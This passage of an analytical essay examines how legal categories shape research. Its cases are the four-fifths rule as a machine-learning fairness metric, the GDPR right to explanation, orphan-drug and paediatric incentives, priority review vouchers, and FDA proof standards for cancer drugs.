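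Most of the ten interviewees expected regulation to help them. One wanted standards as "some common ground where you can stand on", and complained that everyone has a different understanding of what is fair. Fairness researchers had already borrowed a definition from American employment law, with mixed results.

### The four-fifths rule

In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the US Supreme Court ruled against an employer that required intelligence tests and high-school diplomas. These requirements had little to do with job performance and held back a disproportionate number of Black employees. The case established the doctrine of disparate impact, under which a practice that looks neutral can be illegal discrimination even if nobody intended to discriminate.

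Federal agencies later needed a quick way to decide which employers to examine, so their 1978 guidelines included the four-fifths rule, which compares each group's selection rate with the highest group's rate. If an employer hires 60 per cent of the men who apply and 45 per cent of the women, the ratio is 45/60, or 0.75. This is below 0.8, so the agencies would generally regard it as evidence of adverse impact, which for most purposes means the same as disparate impact.

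The guidelines allow exceptions. A ratio below 0.8 may not count if the numbers are small and the difference is not statistically significant, while a ratio above 0.8 may count if the difference is both statistically and practically significant. The table applies the rule and a standard significance test to three imaginary employers.

| Applicants | Men hired | Women hired | Ratio | Below 0.8? | Statistically significant? |
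|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 men, 20 women | 12 (60%) | 9 (45%) | 0.75 | Yes | No |
| 1,000 men, 1,000 women | 600 (60%) | 450 (45%) | 0.75 | Yes | Yes |
| 1,000 men, 1,000 women | 600 (60%) | 500 (50%) | 0.83 | No | Yes |

The small employer fails the four-fifths rule because of a gap of three people, which could easily be chance. The last employer passes, although chance would almost never produce so large a gap among 2,000 applicants.

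#### From guideline to formula

Feldman, Friedler and colleagues (2014), in *Certifying and removing disparate impact*, turned the rule into a criterion for machine learning. They call a set of decisions disparate in its impact if

Pr(YES | minority group) / Pr(YES | majority group) ≤ 0.8,

where Pr(YES | group) is the share of that group who receive the favourable decision. They acknowledged that the Supreme Court had resisted a "rigid mathematical formula", that an employer can justify disparate impact by business necessity, and that their version ignores statistical significance.

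A precise formula allowed them to prove things. Suppose somebody sees only the hiring decisions in the first example and tries to guess each applicant's sex, guessing "man" for everyone hired and "woman" for everyone rejected. The guesses are wrong for the 40 per cent of men who failed and the 45 per cent of women who succeeded, an average error of 42.5 per cent. Tossing a coin would give 50 per cent. Feldman and colleagues showed that whenever the ratio is 0.8 or lower, this average error is at most

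1/2 − β/8,

where β is the share of the minority group that the employer selects. With β at 0.45, the limit is about 44.4 per cent.

An auditor can use this result before an employer has made any decisions. If every possible algorithm for guessing applicants' sex from the rest of their applications has an average error above 44.4 per cent, a hiring program that uses the same information and selects 45 per cent of women can't violate the four-fifths rule. The auditor doesn't need to see the program, which may be a trade secret. Feldman and colleagues also developed a way to "repair" the data by altering the applications so that they no longer reveal sex but keep as much useful information as possible.

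#### What the formula left out

In *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, Watkins, McKenna and Chen (2022) objected that the rule was never the legal test of discrimination. In court, they write, a ratio below 0.8 is neither necessary nor sufficient to establish disparate impact. Judges give more weight to significance tests, and the parties may argue at length about whom to compare. If a fire service in Brooklyn hires few women, for instance, the right comparison might be with the population of Brooklyn or with that of all New York City.

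According to the statute quoted in *Testing the Fairness-Accuracy Improvability of Algorithms* (2024), a complainant must also show which particular practice caused the disparity, unless the parts of the decision process are impossible to separate. The employer can then defend the practice as a business necessity. The formula includes none of these steps. *Fairness and Explainability in Automatic Decision-Making Systems* (2022) similarly criticises computer scientists for modelling an idealised version of the doctrine, when the courts have repeatedly narrowed the real one.

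Watkins and colleagues trace how the meaning changed as researchers generalised the rule.

| | 1978 guidelines | Machine-learning criterion |
|---|---|---|
| A ratio below 0.8 | Is evidence for enforcement agencies | Defines disparate impact |
| Decisions covered | Employment | Any yes-or-no decision |
| Groups covered | Race, sex and ethnic groups | Any protected group |
| Comparison | The group with the highest selection rate | The majority group |
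| Small samples | Exceptions apply | No exceptions |

Because the comparison group changed, the formula would miss a disadvantage to the majority that the original rule would detect. The formula also depends on which outcome counts as favourable. If a lender approves 90 per cent of one group and 75 per cent of another, the ratio of approval rates is 0.83, which passes, but members of the second group are two and a half times as likely to be refused.

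Software spread the threshold further. Watkins and colleagues examined seven toolkits for measuring fairness and found that six suggested a threshold of 80 per cent. One of them, Aequitas, also applied it to other measures, such as the rate at which a system wrongly flags people. IBM's toolkit used it in a tutorial on medical spending. Microsoft's Fairlearn suggested no threshold, but the researchers found a data scientist who had looked for one there and then taken 80 per cent from IBM's toolkit. By February 2022 programmers had downloaded the toolkits at least 600,000 times. *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) calls the four-fifths rule the most common measure of disparate impact.

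The objection is limited because Watkins and colleagues deliberately set aside how enforcement agencies use the rule outside court. An employer who wants to avoid an investigation has good reason to calculate the ratio, even if a judge would later want better statistics. But treating a passing score as proof of legality is a mistake, as is applying a rule about hiring to medicine.

The four-fifths rule did not start research on algorithmic fairness. It was more than 35 years old when Feldman and colleagues wrote their paper, which cites earlier computer scientists who had studied the same rule or reduced bias by other definitions. A US National Science Foundation programme on big data partly funded the paper. The rule's main contribution was a number that researchers could put into an equation and programmers into a toolkit. This shared target probably also enlarged the field by letting researchers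 compare methods, but download figures can't show how much research would have happened without the rule.

The rule helped less with questions that were harder to express as a ratio, such as whether an employer needs a particular test or could use a less discriminatory one. Researchers have since returned to some of these questions. *Testing the Fairness-Accuracy Improvability of Algorithms*, for example, concerns whether an algorithm could be made fairer without becoming less accurate, which is close to what a court or regulator may ask after finding a disparity.

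This history matters for the AI Act because Article 10 sets no maximum gap between groups. Engineers who need a number may borrow the American one, and Watkins and colleagues note that it has already spread to other countries. A European standard could replace it, but researchers would then have a reason to optimise for the new number.

### The disputed right to explanation

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), adopted in 2016 and in effect since 2018, restricts decisions that a computer makes alone and that significantly affect a person, such as refusing a loan. It entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. Recital 71 goes further and mentions a right to an explanation of the decision reached.

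Goodman and Flaxman (2016) argued in *European Union regulations on algorithmic decision-making and a "right to explanation"* that the General Data Protection Regulation would in effect create a right to explanation. They presented this as an opportunity for computer scientists "to take the lead" in designing algorithms that avoid discrimination and that people can understand. The possible fines, up to €20 million or 4 per cent of worldwide revenue, gave companies a reason to want such algorithms.

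They also used a simulation to explain why deleting data on race would not prevent discrimination. In samples of 500 loan applicants, everyone had a 95 per cent chance of repaying. A cautious lender approved people only if it could be statistically confident that their chance exceeded 90 per cent. When non-white applicants made up less than 30 per cent of the sample, the lender refused all of them because it had too little data about them to be confident. Goodman and Flaxman thought hidden problems like this one made it important for people to see how an algorithm reaches its decisions.

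#### Denying the right and inventing a method

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi, three scholars at Oxford, soon rejected the legal claim in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist* (2017). They distinguished between explaining how a system works in general and explaining why it made a specific decision. A lender can list the kinds of data that affect a credit score before anyone applies, but it can tell an applicant how her own data produced her score only afterwards. They concluded that the GDPR required only the general kind of explanation, which they called a "right to be informed". Recital 71 is not legally binding, and an earlier draft had contained a right to explanation that legislators appeared to have left out on purpose.

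Selbst and Powles (2017) replied in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation* that although no single provision is labelled a right to explanation, the right is not "illusory", because the articles on meaningful information support it. Researchers who wanted to build what the law required therefore had two incompatible accounts of what it required.

Wachter and Mittelstadt then worked with the computer scientist Chris Russell on a kind of explanation that did not depend on the answer. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), they proposed telling people what would have needed to be different for them to get the result they wanted. In their example, a lender tells an applicant who earns £30,000 that it would have approved the loan if she had earned £45,000.

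Suppose the lender's program adds 2 points for every £1,000 of income and 5 points for every year in the applicant's current job, and approves anyone who reaches 100 points. An applicant with an income of £30,000 and two years in her job scores 60 + 10 = 70. She would reach 100 with an income of £45,000, or with eight years in the job. The lender can find both answers by changing the inputs and watching the output, so it can explain the refusal without publishing its formula. With a more complex model, a computer has to search for small changes that reverse the decision.

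Counterfactual explanations are meant to help people understand a decision, give them grounds to contest it, and tell them what to change next time. Wachter and colleagues thought the GDPR offered little support for any of these aims and explicitly proposed to go beyond it. They also noted that machine-learning researchers had mostly built explanations for programmers, who wanted to find faults in their models or see which inputs mattered. The legal debate drew attention to the person affected by the decision, who needs different information.

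Such an explanation can still hide discrimination. If the lender required women to earn £45,000 and men only £40,000, a woman would receive a true and useful statement about her income without learning that the threshold for men was lower. Detecting the difference would require comparing many applicants. The lender also has some influence because it can choose among several true explanations. It could tell the applicant to wait six years in her job and never mention her salary.

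#### The court's answer

The dispute about the right lasted until 2025, when the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, ruled on an Austrian case. According to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. When the customer asked for the reasons, Dun & Bradstreet cited trade secrets. The information it did give her suggested that her credit was good.

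The judges held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of how the decision in her case was reached. The company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that she can understand which of her data it used and how. Handing over an algorithm is not enough, because most people could not understand it. If a company believes the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to a court or supervisory authority, which then decides how much the customer may see.

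The ruling supports the view of Goodman and Flaxman, and of Selbst and Powles, that the GDPR contains a meaningful right to explanation. But the court also suggested that a company could tell people how far a change in their data would have led to a different result. This is very close to a counterfactual explanation, which the Oxford researchers had developed more than seven years earlier while arguing that the law did not require one. The court did not credit them, so the resemblance does not prove that they influenced the ruling.

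Research on explanation also predates the GDPR. Programmers of early rule-based AI systems built in simple explanations, and by 2016 machine-learning researchers were holding workshops on making models interpretable. Goodman and Flaxman cite that work. The regulation's clearest effect was to give researchers a new audience and new purposes, above all helping people contest decisions. It may also have attracted more researchers to the subject, but interest was rising anyway as models became harder to understand. Unlike the four-fifths rule, the GDPR contains no numerical threshold, and uncertainty about its meaning seems to have encouraged new ideas rather than a single standard measure.

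Uncertainty also made it hard to know whether the resulting methods satisfied the law. In *The explanation dialogues*, State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025) showed legal experts several explanations of an automated credit decision. Some listed how much each fact about the applicant had raised or lowered the prediction, while others described similar applicants who had received a different decision. Nine experts completed a questionnaire and six gave interviews. The experts found the explanations hard to understand and lacking in information, and the researchers could not say that any of the methods complied with the GDPR. The sample is about as small as Fahimi and colleagues' sample, but if people trained in law struggle with these explanations, rejected applicants will probably struggle at least as much.

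Research projects rarely test explanations or other fairness tools on the people they are meant for. One of the computer scientists interviewed in 2022 could not think of a project that had got as far as involving a real end user. Another wanted to know how users would perceive an algorithm and asked his colleagues instead, which saved the work of recruiting users. The AI Act has since added a right to explanation for decisions based on high-risk systems. State and colleagues did not study that right because the draft Act did not include it when they designed their questions.

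## Drug regulation: categories that carry a reward

Case histories can suggest that a legal category attracted researchers, but they cannot measure how much of the research would have happened anyway. Economists have estimated this for rare diseases. American law defines these diseases by their number of patients and subsidizes companies to develop drugs for them, but not for slightly more common diseases. This subsidy is an important difference from AI law, whose categories mainly bring duties and the threat of fines.

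### The 200,000-patient line

Developing a drug costs roughly the same whether 5,000 people need it or 5 million, so companies had little reason to work on rare diseases. In the decade before 1983, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved only ten drugs for them. Some companies already had compounds that might have helped, but could not patent them or did not expect enough sales to pay for clinical trials. These neglected compounds became known as orphan drugs.

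The Orphan Drug Act of 1983 originally defined a rare disease by profitability. A company had to show that it could not expect to recover a drug's costs from American sales. This was difficult to prove, and few companies responded. In 1984 Congress introduced a simpler test, under which a disease is rare if it affects fewer than 200,000 people in the United States. *The Orphan Drug Act at 35* (Bagley, Berger and colleagues, 2019) quotes a government inspector's description of this number as "an arbitrary ceiling" based on estimates for narcolepsy and multiple sclerosis.

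Like a compute threshold, a patient count is easy to apply but only a rough substitute for what legislators cared about. A drug with few patients can make a lot of money if its price is high enough. Genentech's growth hormone Protropin, an orphan drug, had American sales of $157 million in 1990, according to a document published by the campaign group Knowledge Ecology International.

A company first asks the FDA to designate its drug as an orphan drug. The designation entitles the company to a tax credit on clinical trials. If the FDA later approves the drug, the company gets seven years of market exclusivity. During that time the FDA cannot approve the same drug from a competitor for the same use, unless the competitor's version is clinically superior. Congress has changed the terms several times.

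| Reward | Early terms | Terms in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tax credit | 50% of the cost of clinical trials | 25%, after a tax law of 2017 |
| Market exclusivity | Seven years | Seven years, explicitly limited to the approved use |
| Exemption from Medicare price negotiation | None, as Medicare did not negotiate prices | Covers drugs approved only for rare diseases, even if for several |

### Drugs and patients before and after the Act

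Between 2006 and 2015 the FDA approved 274 orphan drugs, compared with ten in the decade before the Orphan Drug Act. Drug development as a whole also grew over those years, so *Does Misery Love Company?* (Lichtenberg and Waldfogel, 2009) compares orphan drugs with all others. The two groups grew at about the same rate from 1979 to 1983. By 1998 there were more than five times as many orphan drugs as in 1979, but fewer than twice as many other drugs.

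One weakness of this comparison is that the FDA counts a drug as an orphan only if a company applies for the status, so the number of orphan drugs would rise even if companies merely relabelled drugs they were already developing.

Lichtenberg and Waldfogel also looked for effects on patients, using data on 479 medical conditions. They estimated that before the Act, doctors prescribed a drug to 45 per cent of patients with a relatively rare condition (25th percentile of prevalence) and 62 per cent of patients with a relatively common one (75th percentile). After the Act, the estimates were 45 and 59 per cent, so the gap narrowed only because the estimate for common conditions fell.

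The results on deaths are more favourable to the Act. The share of deaths before age 55 fell from 21 to 16 per cent for the rarer conditions, and from 13 to 11 per cent for the more common ones. It also fell faster for conditions treated more often with orphan drugs. However, the extra decline for a condition with average use of these drugs was only 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points, compared with an overall decline of 6.7 points.

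### New trials on 1,023 rare diseases

*Do Market Incentives Generate Innovation or Balkanization?* (Yin, 2006) avoided the labelling problem by using a fixed list of diseases. A patients' organisation had compiled the list shortly after the Act passed, before companies had much time to define new diseases. Yin found that 1,023 of the listed diseases stayed below 200,000 patients and 148 always had more. He used trade publications to count the new clinical trials for each disease from 1981 to 1994. The table gives yearly averages calculated from his counts.

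| | New trials a year, 1981–1983 | New trials a year, 1984–1994 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,023 rare diseases | 11 | 72 | 6.4-fold |
| 148 more common diseases | 19 | 70 | 3.6-fold |

If trials on rare diseases had grown only as fast as the others, there would have been about 41 a year after 1984 instead of 72. Yin's regression gives a slightly smaller effect, an increase of 68 per cent over what would have happened without the Act. The published version gives 69 per cent, according to *A Primer on the Orphan Drug Market* (Winegarden 2012). All three estimates imply that the Act produced about 30 of the 72 trials a year. Someone who only compared the years before and after the Act would have attributed 61 trials a year to it.

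The estimate could still be too high. Yin had only three years of data from before the change, during which trials on rare diseases were already growing faster, from 7 to 16, than trials on the more common diseases, which went from 15 to 24. Companies may also have moved money from diseases just above the line to diseases below it, in which case the comparison would count shifted research as new research.

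In its first three years, the Act nearly tripled the rate of new trials on rare diseases, but its later effect was less than half as large. For diseases with fewer than 100,000 patients, Yin (2008) thinks companies were mostly finishing drugs they had shelved. *Market incentives and pharmaceutical innovation* concludes that only the more prevalent rare diseases saw a sustained increase, because a tax credit makes trials cheaper without adding to a drug's sales. But in the paper's 2006 draft, only nine diseases had between 100,000 and 200,000 patients, and the difference between them and the rarer diseases was not statistically significant.

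The subsidy's limits are clearer. Almost 800 of the 1,023 rare diseases had no new trial in the eleven years after 1984.

Yin also studied six diseases, including AIDS and multiple sclerosis, that lost the reward when they passed 200,000 patients during the period. New trials on them then fell by about 30 per cent relative to similar diseases. This would be expected if a legal category redirects research, but the numbers are small. The other five diseases besides AIDS had only seven new trials between them in 1990.

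### Dividing a common disease

As trials on the six diseases fell, trials on rare subgroups of the same diseases almost quadrupled. A company that could no longer claim the credit for multiple sclerosis as a whole could still claim it for a form of the disease with fewer than 200,000 patients. Yin uses the term "balkanization" for artificially dividing a disease to obtain the reward.

Yin's example is Spheramine, a treatment for Parkinson's disease from Titan Pharmaceuticals. Parkinson's is too common to qualify for orphan status, but fewer than 200,000 Americans had it in its late stages, and the FDA granted Spheramine the status for those patients. Titan may have expected the treatment to help everyone with Parkinson's. If so, it could have run trials only on late-stage patients, claimed the tax credit, and relied on doctors to prescribe the treatment to the others. Doctors may prescribe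 a drug for uses the FDA has not approved, although companies may not advertise those uses. Yin offers the case as an illustration and gives no evidence of what Titan knew.

An invented example shows when this strategy pays. Suppose a drug could help 400,000 people and earns $1,000 per patient before trial costs, and its trials cost $300 million. If the company seeks approval for a subgroup of just under 200,000, it recovers half the trial costs, but the ban on advertising means it reaches only 60 per cent of the other patients.

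| | Approval for everyone | Approval for the subgroup |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings from approved use | $400 million | $200 million |
| Earnings from other patients | None | $120 million |
| Cost of trials after the credit | $300 million | $150 million |
| Profit | $100 million | $170 million |

With a million patients, the company would earn more by seeking approval for everyone, because it would lose too many sales by not advertising. The two strategies are equally profitable at 575,000 patients, or at 387,500 with today's 25 per cent credit. A smaller reward therefore gives fewer companies a reason to divide a disease, but it also does less to encourage genuine research.

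Yin found roughly this pattern. After the Act, trials on rare subgroups grew much faster for diseases with 200,000 to 500,000 patients than for more common diseases. Doctors prescribed the drugs approved for subgroups of common diseases more than three times as often as other orphan drugs approved for the same number of patients, which suggests that many prescriptions went to people outside the subgroup. The subgroup drugs were also 32 per cent less likely to contain a new active molecule.

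Yin estimates that about a quarter of the trials the Act generated were for artificially divided diseases. Some of these, at least 10 per cent of the total, were relabelled trials that companies would have run anyway for the whole disease. The rest were new trials of drugs whose markets were, in Yin's view, too large to justify a subsidy. These figures come from the 2006 draft and are less certain than the estimate for established diseases. Yin chose the 500,000 boundary after seeing where the pattern changed in his data, and a simpler comparison between subgroups of common and rare diseases found no significant difference.

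A subgroup can also be medically real. A cancer drug that attacks one mutation may be useless to patients without it. Yin estimates that, of 240 orphan drugs, roughly 60 were better targeted in this way and roughly 60 came from artificial division. The FDA now accepts a subgroup of a common disease only if some property of the drug makes it unsuitable for the other patients. It can apply this rule well only if it knows as much about the drug as the company does.

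Genetic testing has made real subgroups much easier to find. *Biomarker-Defined Subsets of Common Diseases* (Kesselheim, Treasure and Joffe, 2017) reports that the number of orphan designations roughly doubled in a decade, while more of them covered patients with a particular biological marker. *What Is the Purpose of the Orphan Drug Act?* (Herder, 2017) notes that critics have long called seeking orphan status for subgroups "salami slicing". Bagley and colleagues report that such subgroups accounted for 16 per cent of orphan approvals between 2009 and 2015, and suspect that companies could have developed some of these drugs profitably without help.

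A subsidy covering half the cost of clinical trials, or about a third of a drug's total development cost, raised the number of new trials for established rare diseases by about two thirds. This ratio of reward to added research is the useful measure for comparison with other fields. Companies responded to the wording of the definition as well as its purpose, especially for diseases slightly too common to qualify.

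### The case for and against the reward today

Higher prices have weakened the case for the Orphan Drug Act, because more orphan drugs would now be profitable without it. In the insurance claims that Bagley and colleagues studied, orphan drugs' share of spending on brand-name drugs rose from 7.3 per cent in 1995–2005 to 20.6 per cent in 2006–2016. The Act's exclusivity also matters less than it did, because it outlasted the patents on half the orphan drugs approved between 1985 and 1994 but on only 18 per cent of those approved between 2005 and 2014.

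The Act's defenders point to the American orphan drugs it has helped produce, half of which are the first of their kind, a much higher rate than among other drugs. The Problem Solvers Caucus (2026), a bipartisan group in Congress, says more than 90 per cent of rare diseases still have no approved treatment, and supports a bill to restore the 50 per cent tax credit. Both sides could be right, because the same credit can be unnecessary for a profitable cancer drug but too small for a disease with 500 patients. Yin suggested larger credits, or rewards that also raise revenue, for the smallest markets.

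Recent changes to the law show how its exact wording can affect which patients companies study. In 2021 a federal appeals court ruled in a case brought by Catalyst Pharmaceuticals that exclusivity covered the whole disease named in a drug's designation, even if the company had tested the drug on only some patients. Under that ruling, a company could study only adults, for example, and still block a competitor from selling the same drug for children. The FDA warned that companies would choose "the smallest, easiest-to-study populations". Congress overturned the ruling in February 2026 by limiting exclusivity to the approved use, as Sidley's *The Evolving Global Landscape for Orphan Drug Exclusivity* (2026) explains.

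Until July 2025, a drug could lose its Medicare exemption if it gained a use for a second rare disease, which discouraged companies from studying one. *Early Patterns in Second Orphan Drug Designations* (Patterson, McKeefer and Finegold) reports that 27 orphan drugs received a second designation in the six months after Congress removed this penalty. The study had no comparison group, so it cannot show how many would have received one anyway. A drug still loses the exemption if the FDA approves it for a common disease. This might discourage research on common diseases, but a lawyer interviewed for Bloomberg Government's *Rare Disease Drugmakers Shift Plans After Win in Trump Megabill* had never heard of a company declining such a study for this reason.

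European legislators are trying to match the reward more closely to need. The near-final text of a reform published in March 2026 would cut basic exclusivity for orphan drugs from ten years to nine, but raise it to eleven for drugs that substantially reduce illness or death where no authorised treatment exists. Companies could also no longer collect a separate full period of exclusivity for each new rare use of the same substance, according to Sidley, which would make dividing diseases less profitable.

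### Paediatric exclusivity: six months for testing in children

Doctors have often had to guess a child's dose because companies had tested the drug only on adults. Since 1997, a company that tests a drug on children at the FDA's written request has been able to earn six more months without generic competition. The programme has been permanent since 2012. The company earns the extension for completing the studies, even if they show that the drug does not work in children.

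The extension applies to all the drug's sales, including sales to adults, so its value depends little on how much children need the research. Suppose two companies each spend $20 million on a paediatric trial. One sells a cholesterol drug worth $2 billion a year, almost all of it to adults, and the extension protects about $1 billion of sales. The other sells an epilepsy drug worth $30 million a year, mostly for children, and the extension protects $15 million of sales, less than the trial cost. A company gets nothing for studying an old drug that has no patent or exclusivity left to extend. In 2002 Congress created a separate programme of publicly funded studies for these drugs.

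Supporters of paediatric exclusivity argue that it pays for information doctors can use, at no direct cost to the government. Much of the testing in children was probably new, since companies had seldom done it before the reward existed. But a 2003 law also lets the FDA require paediatric studies of many new drugs, so a simple count of later studies cannot show how many were done for the reward and how many because they were required. Patients and insurers pay for the reward, because they wait six months longer for cheaper generic versions.

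The EU's planned reform would abolish the two extra years of exclusivity that reward paediatric studies of orphan drugs, although a six-month extension of patent-like protection may remain available. Britain is keeping the two-year reward.

### Priority review vouchers

A reward based on sales gives companies little reason to develop drugs for diseases whose patients are too poor to buy them. In 2007 Congress therefore created the priority review voucher for neglected tropical diseases. A company that wins approval for a qualifying drug receives a voucher for a faster FDA review of any other drug, with a target of about six months instead of ten. The company can use the voucher or sell it. For a drug that will earn $1 billion a year, reaching the market four months early brings forward about $330 million of sales. AbbVie paid $350 million for a voucher in 2015.

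Because the voucher is worth the same for every disease on the list, it favours the drugs that are cheapest to get approved, including drugs that already exist. Novartis received the first one in 2009 for Coartem, a malaria treatment that patients in other countries had been taking for years. The voucher led Novartis to seek FDA approval but cannot have caused the drug's development. In 2017 Congress tightened the rules to require at least one new clinical study that was essential to the approval.

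Supporters can point to moxidectin, a treatment for river blindness that the FDA approved in 2018. A non-profit company finished developing it with money from investors who hoped to share the proceeds of a voucher. Earlier researchers had already run the main trials, so the voucher seems to have paid for the last steps rather than the discovery. That still helps patients, but it is a much smaller effect than starting a new line of research. The tropical disease voucher programme has no expiry date.

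Congress added vouchers for rare childhood diseases in 2012. The programme lapsed in December 2024, and Congress revived it in February 2026 through September 2029. Fierce Pharma's *FDA's rare pediatric disease voucher program revived by 2026 government funding bill* reports that the FDA has awarded 63 of these vouchers for drugs against 47 diseases. The patients' organisation NORD (2025) argues that the vouchers have led to breakthroughs, because 43 of the 47 diseases previously had no treatment.

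NORD's figures show that the vouchers went to drugs that patients needed, but not that companies developed the drugs because of the vouchers. Most of these drugs could also qualify for the orphan tax credit and exclusivity, which makes the effect of the voucher hard to isolate. The lapse is also a weak natural experiment, because it lasted just over a year, while a drug takes a decade or more to develop, and companies had reason to expect Congress to renew the programme.

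When Congress revived the vouchers, it also ordered the Government Accountability Office, its audit agency, to study whether they work. According to JD Supra's *A Closer Look at FDA Policies Included in the Consolidated Appropriations Act*, the study is due within five years. That deadline, February 2031, is more than a year after the programme next expires, so Congress may have to decide whether to renew it again before seeing the results.

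## Drug and device regulation: categories that set the standard of proof

A company may not sell a new drug until it has shown that the drug works. Orphan status, paediatric exclusivity and vouchers all add rewards to this basic rule. Although the rule itself offers no reward for treating any particular disease, it affects which drugs companies develop because some benefits take much longer to prove than others.

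### Two trials and three phases

Before 1962, American law required companies to show only that a new drug was safe. After thalidomide, a sedative sold mainly outside the United States, caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, Congress amended the law in 1962 to also require "substantial evidence" that a drug was effective. The FDA interpreted this as two adequate and well-controlled clinical trials, according to STAT's *FDA to lower number of trials required for approval of drugs*.

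The second trial mainly protects patients from useless drugs that appear to work by chance. By the usual statistical standard, a useless drug has about a 1 in 40 chance of appearing to help in one trial, but only a 1 in 1,600 chance of doing so in two independent trials. Requiring a second trial also makes it harder to prove that a good drug works. If each trial has a 90 per cent chance of detecting a real benefit, both will detect it only 81 per cent of the time, and the company has to pay for both.

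The FDA's regulations of 1963 also divided the testing before approval into three phases. In phase 1, researchers give the drug to a few people to find a safe dose. In phase 2, they give it to a limited number of patients to look for signs that it works. In phase 3, they run the large trials that supply the proof. Carpenter's history of the FDA treats these phases as a leading example of the agency's conceptual power. Companies now plan budgets around the phases, and investors judge a small drug company largely by the phase its product has reached. Academics use the same terms for trials that nobody intends to submit to the FDA.

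Carpenter's evidence is historical, so it cannot show how the industry would have organised its research without the regulations. Cautious researchers would probably have started with small trials anyway. The regulations gave everyone the same stages with the same names, which have lasted for more than sixty years.

The two-trial rule has not lasted as well. Since 1997 the FDA has been able to accept one trial plus confirming evidence, and in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* (Prasad and Makary, 2026) two of the agency's leaders made this the normal requirement. The confirming evidence can come from animal studies, related diseases or similar drugs. Former FDA officials criticised how the agency had developed and announced the policy (Al-Faruque, *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs*, 2026). The FDA then issued revised draft guidance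 that turned the former exception into the default, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026). If the standard of proof steers research, companies should now start more late-stage projects, especially on diseases with too few patients for two large trials. But this will be hard to test, because the change affects most drugs at once and leaves economists few unaffected drugs for comparison.

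### Why companies avoid long cancer trials

An American patent lasts 20 years, and drug companies usually apply for one when they discover a compound, long before they can sell it. Every year of testing therefore leaves the company one year less to sell the drug without competition.

Budish, Roin and Williams (2015), in *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?*, illustrate the problem by comparing two prostate cancer trials, both published in 2011. One tested a treatment for metastatic cancer, which has spread to distant parts of the body. It took 3 years, because most of these patients die within a few years and the researchers could soon see whether the treatment extended their lives. The other tested a treatment for cancer that had not spread. It took 18 years, because most of these patients live for a long time with or without the treatment. If each drug had needed another four years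 for laboratory work and FDA review, the first would have had 13 years of patent life left and the second none. A private company paid for the first trial, and the US National Cancer Institute paid for the second.

Budish and colleagues found the same pattern in a registry of cancer trials from 1973 to 2011.

| Patients in the trial | Share who survive five years | Number of trials |
|---|---|---|
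| Cancer that has returned after treatment | Low, but not recorded | 17,679 |
| Metastatic cancer | About 10% | 11,923 |
| Cancer that has spread nearby | About 50% | 10,404 |
| Cancer that has not spread | About 70% | 6,083 |
| People without cancer (prevention) | Not applicable | About 500 |

The researchers then divided cancers by organ and stage, which gave 201 groups of patients. Groups with a survival rate 10 percentage points higher had about 9 per cent fewer trials. This does not prove that the length of trials caused the difference, because treatments for early cancers might be scientifically harder to improve, or patients with early cancers might be less willing to try new drugs.

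One way to separate these explanations is to look at blood cancers. Doctors can examine blood and bone marrow to see whether leukaemia is in remission, and the FDA accepts remission as evidence that a drug works. Remission is a surrogate endpoint, a measure that stands in for longer life or better health. In the researchers' sample, the FDA relied on surrogate endpoints for 92 per cent of the drugs it approved for blood cancers, compared with 53 per cent for other cancers.

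Blood cancers had 112 per cent more trials than other cancers with the same survival rate. Adjusting for the number of patients reduces the difference to about 78 per cent, and adjusting instead for the years of life lost to each cancer reduces it to about 59 per cent. The gap appeared only among cancers that patients live with for longer, where a surrogate endpoint saves the most time. Among cancers that kill quickly, the two groups had similar numbers of trials, whereas blood cancers should have had more at every survival rate if they were simply easier to study.

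Public funders also ran fewer trials on patients with good survival prospects, but the drop was steeper for companies. Public bodies funded essentially all of the roughly 120 trials that lasted more than 20 years and had a known sponsor. This comparison is less certain because the registry lists no sponsor for about half of its trials, but the history of cancer prevention supports it. The FDA had approved only six drugs to prevent cancer, and all six approvals relied on surrogate endpoints or publicly funded trials.

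Budish and colleagues estimate that American patients diagnosed with cancer in 2003 lost about 890,000 years of life because of long delays before drugs could be sold. That figure depends on the assumption that research on other cancers would have responded to shorter trials as research on blood cancers did. The study also cannot separate the effect of patents from the impatience of managers and investors, who may dislike slow projects even when the patent would last. The FDA required the same kind of proof for every stage of cancer, and that proof took much longer to gather for early cancer, although the agency never listed early cancer as a low priority.

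### When a surrogate endpoint misleads

A surrogate endpoint is useful to patients only if it predicts an outcome they care about. In 1992 the FDA created accelerated approval, which lets a company sell a drug for a serious disease if the drug affects a surrogate endpoint that is "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit. The company must then run a confirmatory trial.

Olaparib, a drug for ovarian cancer, shows how this can go wrong. The FDA approved it in December 2014 for certain patients with inherited mutations, after a study of 137 patients measured how often their tumours shrank. A later trial randomly assigned 266 patients to olaparib or chemotherapy. *Assessment of Objective Response Rate by Investigator vs. Blinded Independent Central Review* reports that olaparib had a negative effect on survival and that its maker withdrew it for this use.

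*Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* (Tibau, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) tracks all 166 accelerated approvals of cancer drugs from 1992 to 2022. By August 2024, the FDA had converted 102 to regular approval, companies had withdrawn 30, and 34 were still pending. Of the 102 converted approvals, 86 had originally been based on the share of patients whose tumours shrank. Only 34 of the confirmatory trials found that patients lived longer.

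Some of the other drugs improved patients' quality of life, and 46 of the 98 confirmatory trials that the researchers could grade showed a high benefit on a European scale that considers side effects as well as survival. The FDA has sometimes given regular approval to drugs that had not shown a clinical benefit. *Accelerated Approval of Cancer Drugs* (2024), a report from the American Association for Cancer Research, describes a study of 46 accelerated approvals with at least five years for follow-up. The drugs had shown a clinical benefit in 43 per cent of cases, but the FDA had given regular approval in 63 per cent.

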